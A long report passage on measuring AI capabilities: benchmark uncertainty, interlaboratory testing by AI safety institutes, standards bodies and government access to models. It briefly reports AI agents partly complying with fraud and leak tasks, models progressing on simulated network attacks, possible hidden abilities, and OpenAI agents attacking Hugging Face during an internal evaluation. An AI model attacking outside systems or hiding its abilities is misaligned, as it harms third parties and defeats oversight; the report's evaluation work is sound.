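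For dangerous abilities, the bigger worry is scores near 0%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the shortcut gives 0% ± 0, while the Wilson interval goes up to about 16%. Even with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

All these formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks violate this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage or varying the names and numbers in one template. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, was three times as large after accounting for the dependence between questions.

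*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a more direct test with GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the nine extra variants from each template added little information.

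The problem was milder for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu calculated that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Benchmark reports should therefore include the number of independent sources as well as the number of questions.

### The mixed model

NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. Instead of averaging each AI model's results separately, it analyses every model's answers to every question together. In its simplest form, the equation is

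log[p / (1 − p)] = a + d

This is another form of the equation behind CAISI's combined capability scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and its rivals. Here a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty, but harder questions now have lower values. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an average question (d = 0) and a 27% chance of correctly answering a hard one (d = −2).

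The equation is "mixed" because it gives each tested AI model its own fixed ability but treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width the method estimates from the data. The tester calculates generalized accuracy by averaging the predicted chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no test question had.

NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

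On GPQA-Diamond, the methods produced similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the shortcut's intervals were much wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, the shortcut again gave the widest intervals, using repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The mixed model's further narrowing depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which testers can partly check against the data.

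NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can rank two models correctly on its own questions and still be poor evidence of which would do better on new ones.

The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied more between attempts at the same question on the logic task, and more between questions on the table task. More attempts per question would therefore help more with the precision of the logic score, and more questions with that of the table score. NIST made similar comparisons between languages using Global-MMLU Lite.

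**Labelled difficulty.** GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled each question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. The estimated difficulties for the AI models had almost the same median in all three groups, although chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, a laboratory shouldn't assume that a model which fails the "undergraduate" questions in a weapons-related test will also fail the "expert" ones.

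Twenty-two models is a small group for this kind of statistics. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 test conditions with related methods, which educational testers designed for many pupils and few questions. AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions. They found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their warning that even 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. NIST's comparison of whole groups of questions is safer than its estimate for any single question, because errors in individual estimates tend to average out. A tester who wants to discard a question because the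 mixed model flags it as odd should read the question first.

### Random and systematic error

Metrologists have long distinguished random error, which varies between repeats of a measurement, from systematic error. NIST's guidelines for physical measurements define systematic error as the average of infinitely many repeats under the same conditions, minus the true value.

By this definition, the variation in a model's answers is random error. Error from the random choice of questions is systematic for anyone who keeps using the same test, because infinitely many repeats would give the exact benchmark accuracy but would not change its distance from the generalized accuracy. The generalized interval is useful because it includes a statistical estimate of the likely size of that distance.

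Generalized accuracy describes performance beyond a test's own questions only if those questions resemble a random sample from the population that matters, and test writers don't sample that way. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its generalized accuracy therefore applies to other questions that would pass the same filter, not to science as a whole. Writers of hacking tests favour tasks that a computer can grade. If those tasks are easier than real attacks, the score will overestimate how often a model would succeed at real attacks, and adding more such tasks will narrow the uncertainty interval without correcting that error.

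Weak elicitation is another systematic error. If a poor prompt or bad agent software holds the model back, it will do so in every repeat. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this matters for rankings on 22 agent benchmarks. It scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only real differences. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its agent software) scored at least 0.93. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did better with one agent program and some with another. Testers would have to try more agent programs to raise those scores much, since even infinitely many similar tasks would have added less than 0.1.

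Physical laboratories include errors like these in an uncertainty budget, a list of every known source of error with an estimate of its size. The international guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), sets general rules for a wide range of measurements. It calls an estimate "Type A" if it comes from statistics and "Type B" if it comes from anything else, such as a calibration certificate or expert judgement. If the sources are independent, the laboratory combines their standard uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

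NIST gives the example of calibrating an end gauge, a block of known length that workshops use as a reference. The combined uncertainty is 34 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The standard block used for comparison contributes 25 nanometres, and a possible temperature difference between the blocks contributes 16.6. The scatter in repeated observations contributes only 5.8, and eliminating it would reduce the combined uncertainty to 33.

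An AI laboratory could do the same. These figures are invented, apart from the first, which comes from the worked example:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | How the laboratory might estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and varying answers | 2.5 points | Type A, from the test results |
| Mistakes by the automated grader | 1.5 points | Type A, from a sample that people also graded |
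| Choice of agent software | 4.0 points | Type B, from experience with other models |
| Combined | 4.9 points | Root of the sum of squares |

The 95% interval would be about ±9.7 points instead of ±5.0, and unlimited further attempts would narrow it only to ±9.5. An uncertainty figure can change type even if the error stays the same. If the laboratory ran the test with several agent programs, it could estimate the effect of the software statistically, and the 4.0 would become a Type A figure.

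A symmetrical interval still describes elicitation badly, because a capability score is a lower bound and the uncertainty lies mostly above it. Metrologists normally correct a result for a known bias, but here testers know only the bias's likely direction, not its size. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that testers report how the result changes with design choices such as temperature and scoring method. For a dangerous-capability test, this is probably more honest than reporting a single combined figure, and it would give officials a better basis for judging a score close to a legal limit.

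An uncertainty budget cannot account for measuring the wrong construct, such as success at hacking puzzles when the concern is attacks on defended networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists weak construct validity among the common faults of AI benchmarks and audits, especially for abstract qualities such as deception.

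## Comparing laboratories and writing standards

A laboratory can list every source of error it knows about and still get the wrong answer because it missed one. To check for this, several laboratories usually measure the same thing. If their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, either somebody has made a mistake or the method leaves too much to each laboratory's discretion. A written standard can then specify the choices that were found to affect the results.

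### Traceability

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to an agreed reference, with a stated uncertainty at each link. In the United States, an inspector checks a butcher's scale with weights that a state laboratory has calibrated. That laboratory checks its own weights against ones calibrated by NIST, and NIST's weights are traceable to the kilogram, which since 2019 has been defined by a fixed constant of physics. A pound of meat is therefore the same on a butcher's scale in Ohio as on one in Oregon, even though nobody has compared the two scales directly.

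A score on a hacking test can't be traced through a chain of calibrations to a unit, because hacking ability has no unit. Two laboratories can prove that they used identical copies of a model and a benchmark, but that doesn't show that either laboratory's score is correct.

Some useful measurements have no natural unit. The octane number of petrol, for instance, is defined by a procedure. A technician runs the fuel in a standard engine and finds the mixture of two reference liquids that knocks just as much. The octane number is the percentage of one of those liquids, isooctane, in the mixture. Of the two official procedures, the gentler one usually gives a figure eight to ten points higher for the same fuel. American pumps display the average of the two.

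A dangerous-capability score could be defined in the same way, using a written procedure and two frozen models with public weights to mark fixed points on the scale, as the two liquids do for octane. Laboratories could then agree on a number. But octane numbers are useful because knocking in the test engine has a known relationship to knocking in cars, and agreement between laboratories can't show that a capability score has a similar relationship to real attacks.

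### What a comparison between laboratories can show

In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, and each reports its result before seeing anyone else's. Statisticians then separate two kinds of variation:

s²(reproducibility) = s²(repeatability) + s²(between laboratories)

Repeatability is the spread in results when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories run it. If results vary much more between laboratories than within them, more repeats in any one laboratory won't help much, and the organiser should look for differences in method.

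A model with public weights is well suited to comparing laboratories because every copy is identical and testing doesn't use it up. A closed model is harder to use because its developer may change it, or the software around it, between laboratories' tests. With either kind of model, a comparison can show that laboratories disagree, but not that they all make the same mistake.

### The 2024 pilot

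The nearest thing to such a comparison for AI took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights from Meta, and met weekly to discuss the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public benchmarks:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
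|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much they let the model write. After debugging, the standard deviation between institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

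The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the combined standard error. Chance is even less likely to explain the gap than this ratio suggests, because both institutes used the same questions. The worked examples may explain it, since the American and Singaporean institutes had shared one set.

For SQuAD 2.0, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British and Singaporean institutes gave only basic ones. The British and American institutes reported error margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the standard deviation between the three institutes' scores was 4.7 points. If a regulator had set a limit of 80, the same model would have scored above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

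Three laboratories are too few for a precise estimate of the spread, and Llama 3.1 is an old model. The institutes chose GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 to practise joint testing, knowing that both benchmarks were probably saturated. The pilot is still good evidence that a laboratory's own error bar can leave out most of the error.

Joint debugging is a weaker check than a blind comparison because laboratories that can see each other's results may stop looking for mistakes once those results agree. Registering methods in advance, which the institutes discussed, would help.

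### Disagreements about grading

Later exercises covered more languages and harder tasks, but the institutes divided the work more than they repeated each other's tests. In the second exercise, in 2025, Singapore tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, while other institutes translated prompts and checked the grading. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, to see whether a slightly different computing set-up affected the results.

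The largest recorded disagreements were between people and the language model that graded the answers. They differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, the tested model had begun with a warning and then given harmful information, and the grading model had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

People also had to decide whose law and customs applied. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense in that setting. Two laboratories could carefully follow the same instructions and still reach different verdicts.

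The third exercise tested AI agents. In one part, led by Singapore, agents faced tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one grading model disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Some agents started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed them for partly complying, while some grading models passed them because the task was unfinished. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

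BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports similar gaps between human and automated graders in a separate test by those two countries.

The grading models were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. If every laboratory used the same lenient grader, their scores could agree closely and all be wrong.

### Comparing settings

The other part of the third exercise, led by the UK, concerned hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from an easier benchmark, InterCode. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the same tools and temperature. Each then changed one setting at a time.

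The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. Seah and colleagues report that a higher temperature hurt Model E but not Model F. The short account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverses the two models.

This is somewhat reassuring after the pilot, but the exercise wasn't designed to measure differences between laboratories. The statistical model that fitted best had terms for the tasks, the AI models and the settings, but none for the institute that ran the test. UK AISI also reported that agents ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and these bugs may have lowered the scores.

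Neither the second nor the third exercise lists the United States as a participant, though the third used Cybench software written by CAISI.

### The UK–US test of Kimi K3

The American and British institutes worked together again in July 2026, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. They published a preliminary assessment a week after its release, before the weights were due to become public. As CAISI (2026) reported, it had two main parts:

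- **ExploitBench:** 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 tasks.
- **The Last Ones:** a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

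One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is better evidence about small, poorly protected companies than about banks.

The two institutes published one set of results, which drew on the expertise of both but doesn't show whether either would have reached the same figures alone. They could have run ExploitBench separately and published both scores, though probably not within a week. The extra time would be worth it for a test with legal consequences.

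### What the network agreed on

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the international network published a list of points on which its members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before building or running it.
- Report methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose the settings accordingly.
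- Check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- Support the validity of results with uncertainty estimates and realistic conditions.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

These eight rules are sensible, but two laboratories could follow them all and still disagree by nine points, as the British and American institutes did on SQuAD 2.0. The members did not choose a common test or say how much disagreement between laboratories is acceptable. Their July guidance goes further on comparability by requiring the same scoring for every model, but it does not cover safeguard tests or uplift studies and mostly leaves agents to other documents.

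The network also listed five open questions. By July, as UK AISI reported, members had published papers on three of them:

| Open question | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm? | No member paper listed |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France: identify the decision that the results could change, and start with light tests |
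| What should they publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except hazardous test data and details of successful attacks |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No member paper listed |
| How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models? | Singapore: build realistic environments and examine how a system reached its result as well as the result |

The first question is the most important for licensing, since a score can't justify a limit until someone has linked it to a harm.

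National interests also limit what such a network can settle. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced the list, says the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in these discussions.

### How a method becomes a written standard

A formal standard needs the consent of a committee. At the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, the process has five steps:

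1. **Proposal.** A member, usually a national standards body, proposes a topic. Other members vote on it, and several must promise to send experts.
2. **Working drafts.** A small group of those experts writes the text.
3. **Committee drafts.** National delegations comment, and the group revises the text until there is consensus. This means that nobody important keeps up a serious objection, not that everyone agrees.
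4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication,** after a final vote if the text has changed in substance.

This usually takes about three years. The committee then reviews the standard at least every five years and can confirm, revise or withdraw it.

The relevant committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its main publications on management and testing include:

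| Document | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | 2022 | Measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Assessing the effects of an AI system on people and society |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Requirements for bodies that audit organisations against 42001 |

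ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known AI standard, because a company can get a certificate for meeting it. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own work. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company with a very dangerous model could still be certified.

Standards for measuring the newest systems are much further behind. Schlenoff noted in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026) that AI agents had no consensus standards yet. His NIST colleague Jesse Dunietz told a conference in May that standards experts had "barely got our hands around" measuring older predictive systems, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

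### NIST's zero drafts

With its zero drafts, NIST is trying to speed up the early steps of writing a standard by giving a committee a nearly complete text instead of a title and a paragraph. This also lets people who could never spend three years on a committee contribute an afternoon's work to a draft.

The testing draft is meant to go first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States at SC 42. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) says the agency expected to have no more influence after that than any other contributor. SC 42 could rewrite or reject the draft.

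NIST began the project in March 2025 with two topics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the first full draft, on describing datasets and models, in July 2026. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of that month, according to NIST's project page. If SC 42 accepted a finished version in early 2027 and took the usual three years, the standard would appear in 2030. The project may well shorten the committee stage, but no draft has yet completed the process to show whether it does.

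The testing draft would not make laboratories' scores comparable either. NIST plans a general framework for choosing tests and says the field is changing too fast for a specific technical standard.

### European standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks and keep logs, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request.

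According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which authorities can overturn only by showing that a provider does not comply with the law despite following the standard. Providers may use another method, but they must then prove that it complies with the law.

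Work on the European standards fell badly behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the main high-risk rules were due to apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that if a delayed draft did well at the enquiry stage, they would skip the final vote and save the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary.

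The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems before most of the standards were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026).

By December 2026, one of the main standards had legal effect:

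| Standard | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, eight months late; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, 15 months late; publication listed for May 2027 |

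Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates for the first, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* give those for the last two. Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the first citation.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. Following it creates no presumption that the provider's system is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything", which overstates its effect.

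None of these standards sets a test for the dangerous abilities of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act covers those models under separate rules, which apply above a compute threshold and rely for now on a code of practice. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but following it doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

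### Objections to the process

Consensus is too slow for tests that stay useful for only about two years. A committee that started work on a benchmark today would probably publish it after the best models had saturated it. Defenders of consensus can argue that the delay allows more scrutiny and that informal guidance can fill the gap. The international network finished its first guidance about seven months after the San Diego meeting. That guidance is voluntary, however, and a court would probably give it less weight than a text that had been through a public enquiry and a vote. Europe's shortcut of skipping the final vote also has a drawback, because that vote was the national bodies' last chance to stop a text that had changed since the enquiry.

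Critics also complain that companies fill most of the seats on standards committees. Committee work is usually unpaid and takes years, so the people who do it tend to have employers with an interest in the outcome. A developer's staff could write requirements that are vague or that their company already meets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, sees industry leadership as a strength and wants voluntary standards based on practical experience. This view has some merit, because few people outside the companies have run models as large as theirs.

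European standards bodies have tried to widen participation. Their AI committee has a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But ANEC can only advise, because national standards bodies cast the votes. Paying independent experts to take part would probably widen participation more than inviting further comments would.

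The most serious objection is that a standard may keep a bad method in use. In the third joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, so a committee could reasonably have written 2.5 million into a standard. In July 2026, the American and British institutes gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on their simulated network. The tasks were longer, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a laboratory that kept to the 2.5 million limit could have badly underestimated the model while complying with the standard.

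NIST's approach is to standardise only general concepts, which avoids writing a bad number into a standard but lets laboratories disagree. A better compromise would be to put the slow-changing parts in the standard, such as definitions, reporting rules and the procedure for comparing laboratories. A public institute could keep the tasks, token limits and reference models in a separate list and update it every few months. Companies would object that the institute could change the test after they had built a model, so a fair scheme would need advance notice of changes and an overlap period in which laboratories ran both the old and new versions.

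## Who runs the tests, and how they get access to models

The American and British institutes can test the most advanced models before release only because developers agree to share them. In autumn 2026, Britain lost this early access for 17 days after the White House asked American companies to hold back their new models.

### Three arrangements

A government institute can test models itself, private evaluators can test them under the institute's rules, or developers can test their own models and report what they find.

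| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | The developer and the government, plus the public if the institute publishes | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| Accredited private evaluator | The developer, unless a neutral body assigns one | Whoever the rules or the contract name | The developer, unless a law requires the test |
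| Developer tests itself | The developer | The developer, which decides what to tell others | The developer, unless a law requires a report |

The main argument for government testing is that weapons knowledge is secret. The UK government also cited this secrecy when it founded its institute in 2023, and complained that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality.

Developers know their models best and can test them at every stage of training, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders who rely on public information can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

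Private evaluators can add people and skills that a small institute lacks. At present, though, they usually work under a private contract with the developer, which can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

The European Union mixes these arrangements. Its code of practice for the most capable models calls for developers to give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune (2026) reported. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in lending, assess their own systems, contrary to Fortune's statement that these systems need an external conformity assessment. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as certain medical devices, that already needed one.

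### The American access agreements

In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee about two kinds of agreement that its testing centre, then called CAISI, had made.

The centre had memoranda of understanding with leading developers, the British institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The memoranda with developers have three main terms:

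- **Access before and after release.** A second test is useful because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards, and attackers may have found new methods.
- **A waiver of the terms of service.** Companies normally forbid users to attack a model's safeguards. Without a waiver, a government tester could lose its account for doing its job.
- **Confidential results.** The centre shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards. The centre also uses the findings to improve its own methods.

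The centre has research agreements with evaluators and universities, including METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks and to commercial data on how AI is spreading, and let it share benchmarks it has improved. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, came from one such agreement. More than 290 other organisations have joined through a consortium.

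Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to sign, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, the centre later renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow tests in classified settings.

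Most of the centre's staff are not weapons specialists, so it relies on TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency task force that it chairs. The Department of Energy can contribute knowledge of nuclear weapons, for example, and the National Security Agency (NSA) knowledge of cyberattacks. Specialists from these agencies can take part in the evaluations and comment on them, and the centre passes the findings to national security officials. A developer can therefore deal with one office instead of six, and the agencies don't each have to negotiate access to the same model.

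### What voluntary access leaves out

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only body outside the United States that got access to assess the model, and it published an evaluation within a week.

By late September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute.

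The administration then dropped its request, The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. A developer could easily release a model in that time. Britain lost and regained its access without any change in the law.

Pre-release access also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The centre has tested some unreleased models, but the developer decides which ones to offer and when. A company might use a powerful model to write software or run experiments for months before it considers selling it, or might never sell it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal evaluation, so the danger doesn't come only from customers' use of a model.

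For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A law could also require a test when a developer first lets its staff use a model, or first lets a model run unsupervised for long periods. Enforcing such a law would require a way to detect undeclared models, perhaps through records of computing use.

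Testers also need more than permission to ask a model questions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared names for three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the model's inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. A tester with only black-box access has a harder time telling whether a model is hiding an ability. But wider access to a model's weights gives thieves more chances to steal them, so the tester needs good security.

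Even complete access to a model doesn't give testers control over what happens after the tests. In November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The public also learns less about American models than about Chinese ones. All the model assessments since mid-2025 on NIST's list of the centre's news are about Chinese models, although they include American models for comparison. Anyone can download a model with public weights, so the centre doesn't need a confidential agreement to test one. The most capable American models are closed, and the centre's detailed findings about them mostly stay between the government and the developer.

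### How accreditation works

If private evaluators are to do some of the testing, a regulator needs a way to tell the competent ones from the rest. In other fields, it relies on accreditation, which usually works like this:

1. **A competence standard.** For testing laboratories, this is ISO/IEC 17025. It covers staff skills, suitable methods, equipment, records, measurement uncertainty and impartiality.
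2. **A scope.** The laboratory lists the tests for which it wants accreditation. A laboratory with accreditation to measure lead in water can't use it as proof that it can measure lead in paint.
3. **An assessment.** Specialists visit, inspect the records and watch staff carry out tests.
4. **Proficiency tests.** These are interlaboratory comparisons in which the organiser also grades each laboratory on how close it gets to the right answer.
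5. **Surveillance.** The accreditation body returns at intervals, and can suspend a laboratory or narrow its scope.

NIST runs its own accreditation programme, which covers the laboratories that test cryptographic modules. Britain's national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

Organisers commonly grade a proficiency test with a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation the organiser allows. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning.

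The 2024 pilot with Llama 3.1 shows how proficiency testing could work for AI. If the organiser had set the accepted score on the GSM8K mathematics test at 96 and σ at 1 point, Singapore's first result, 89.9, would have given a z-score of −6.1, a clear failure. Its result after debugging, 96.2, would have passed with a z-score of 0.2, and the British result, 94.8, with −1.2. A proficiency test could therefore have caught Singapore's software problem before it affected a real decision.

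The 96 and the 1 are invented, however. Nobody has established accepted values for dangerous-capability tests, which is one of the main gaps for AI evaluators, though a frozen reference model could supply them. There is also no settled test method to put in a laboratory's scope. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for people who audit a company's AI management system, but someone can be good at checking whether a company reviews its risks without knowing how to test a model's hacking ability.

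Assessors are scarce too. A report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended investing more in training people to audit AI systems. Accreditors would also have to recheck laboratories unusually often, because a laboratory's agent software may be too weak to test the next generation of models, whereas a method for measuring lead may stay sound for a decade.

Several groups are trying to fill these gaps. IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined a consortium on AI that UKAS helped to form. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set requirements for evaluating AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with tiers and specialities, so that a firm could qualify to test for cyber risks without claiming skill in biology.

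They also propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible. A licence that required only "an independent audit" would not specify which level was needed.

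### The clearinghouse proposal

Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but the auditor may still be lenient with a company that pays it. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse to address this problem. It would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit the firms that met them and oversee their work. It would also assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not choose a lenient one. Fees from developers that opted in would finance the system.

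The think tank argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by evaluators they chose. This overlooks the work of the American and British institutes, but it fairly describes most other testing. The think tank compares its plan with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board oversees the auditors.

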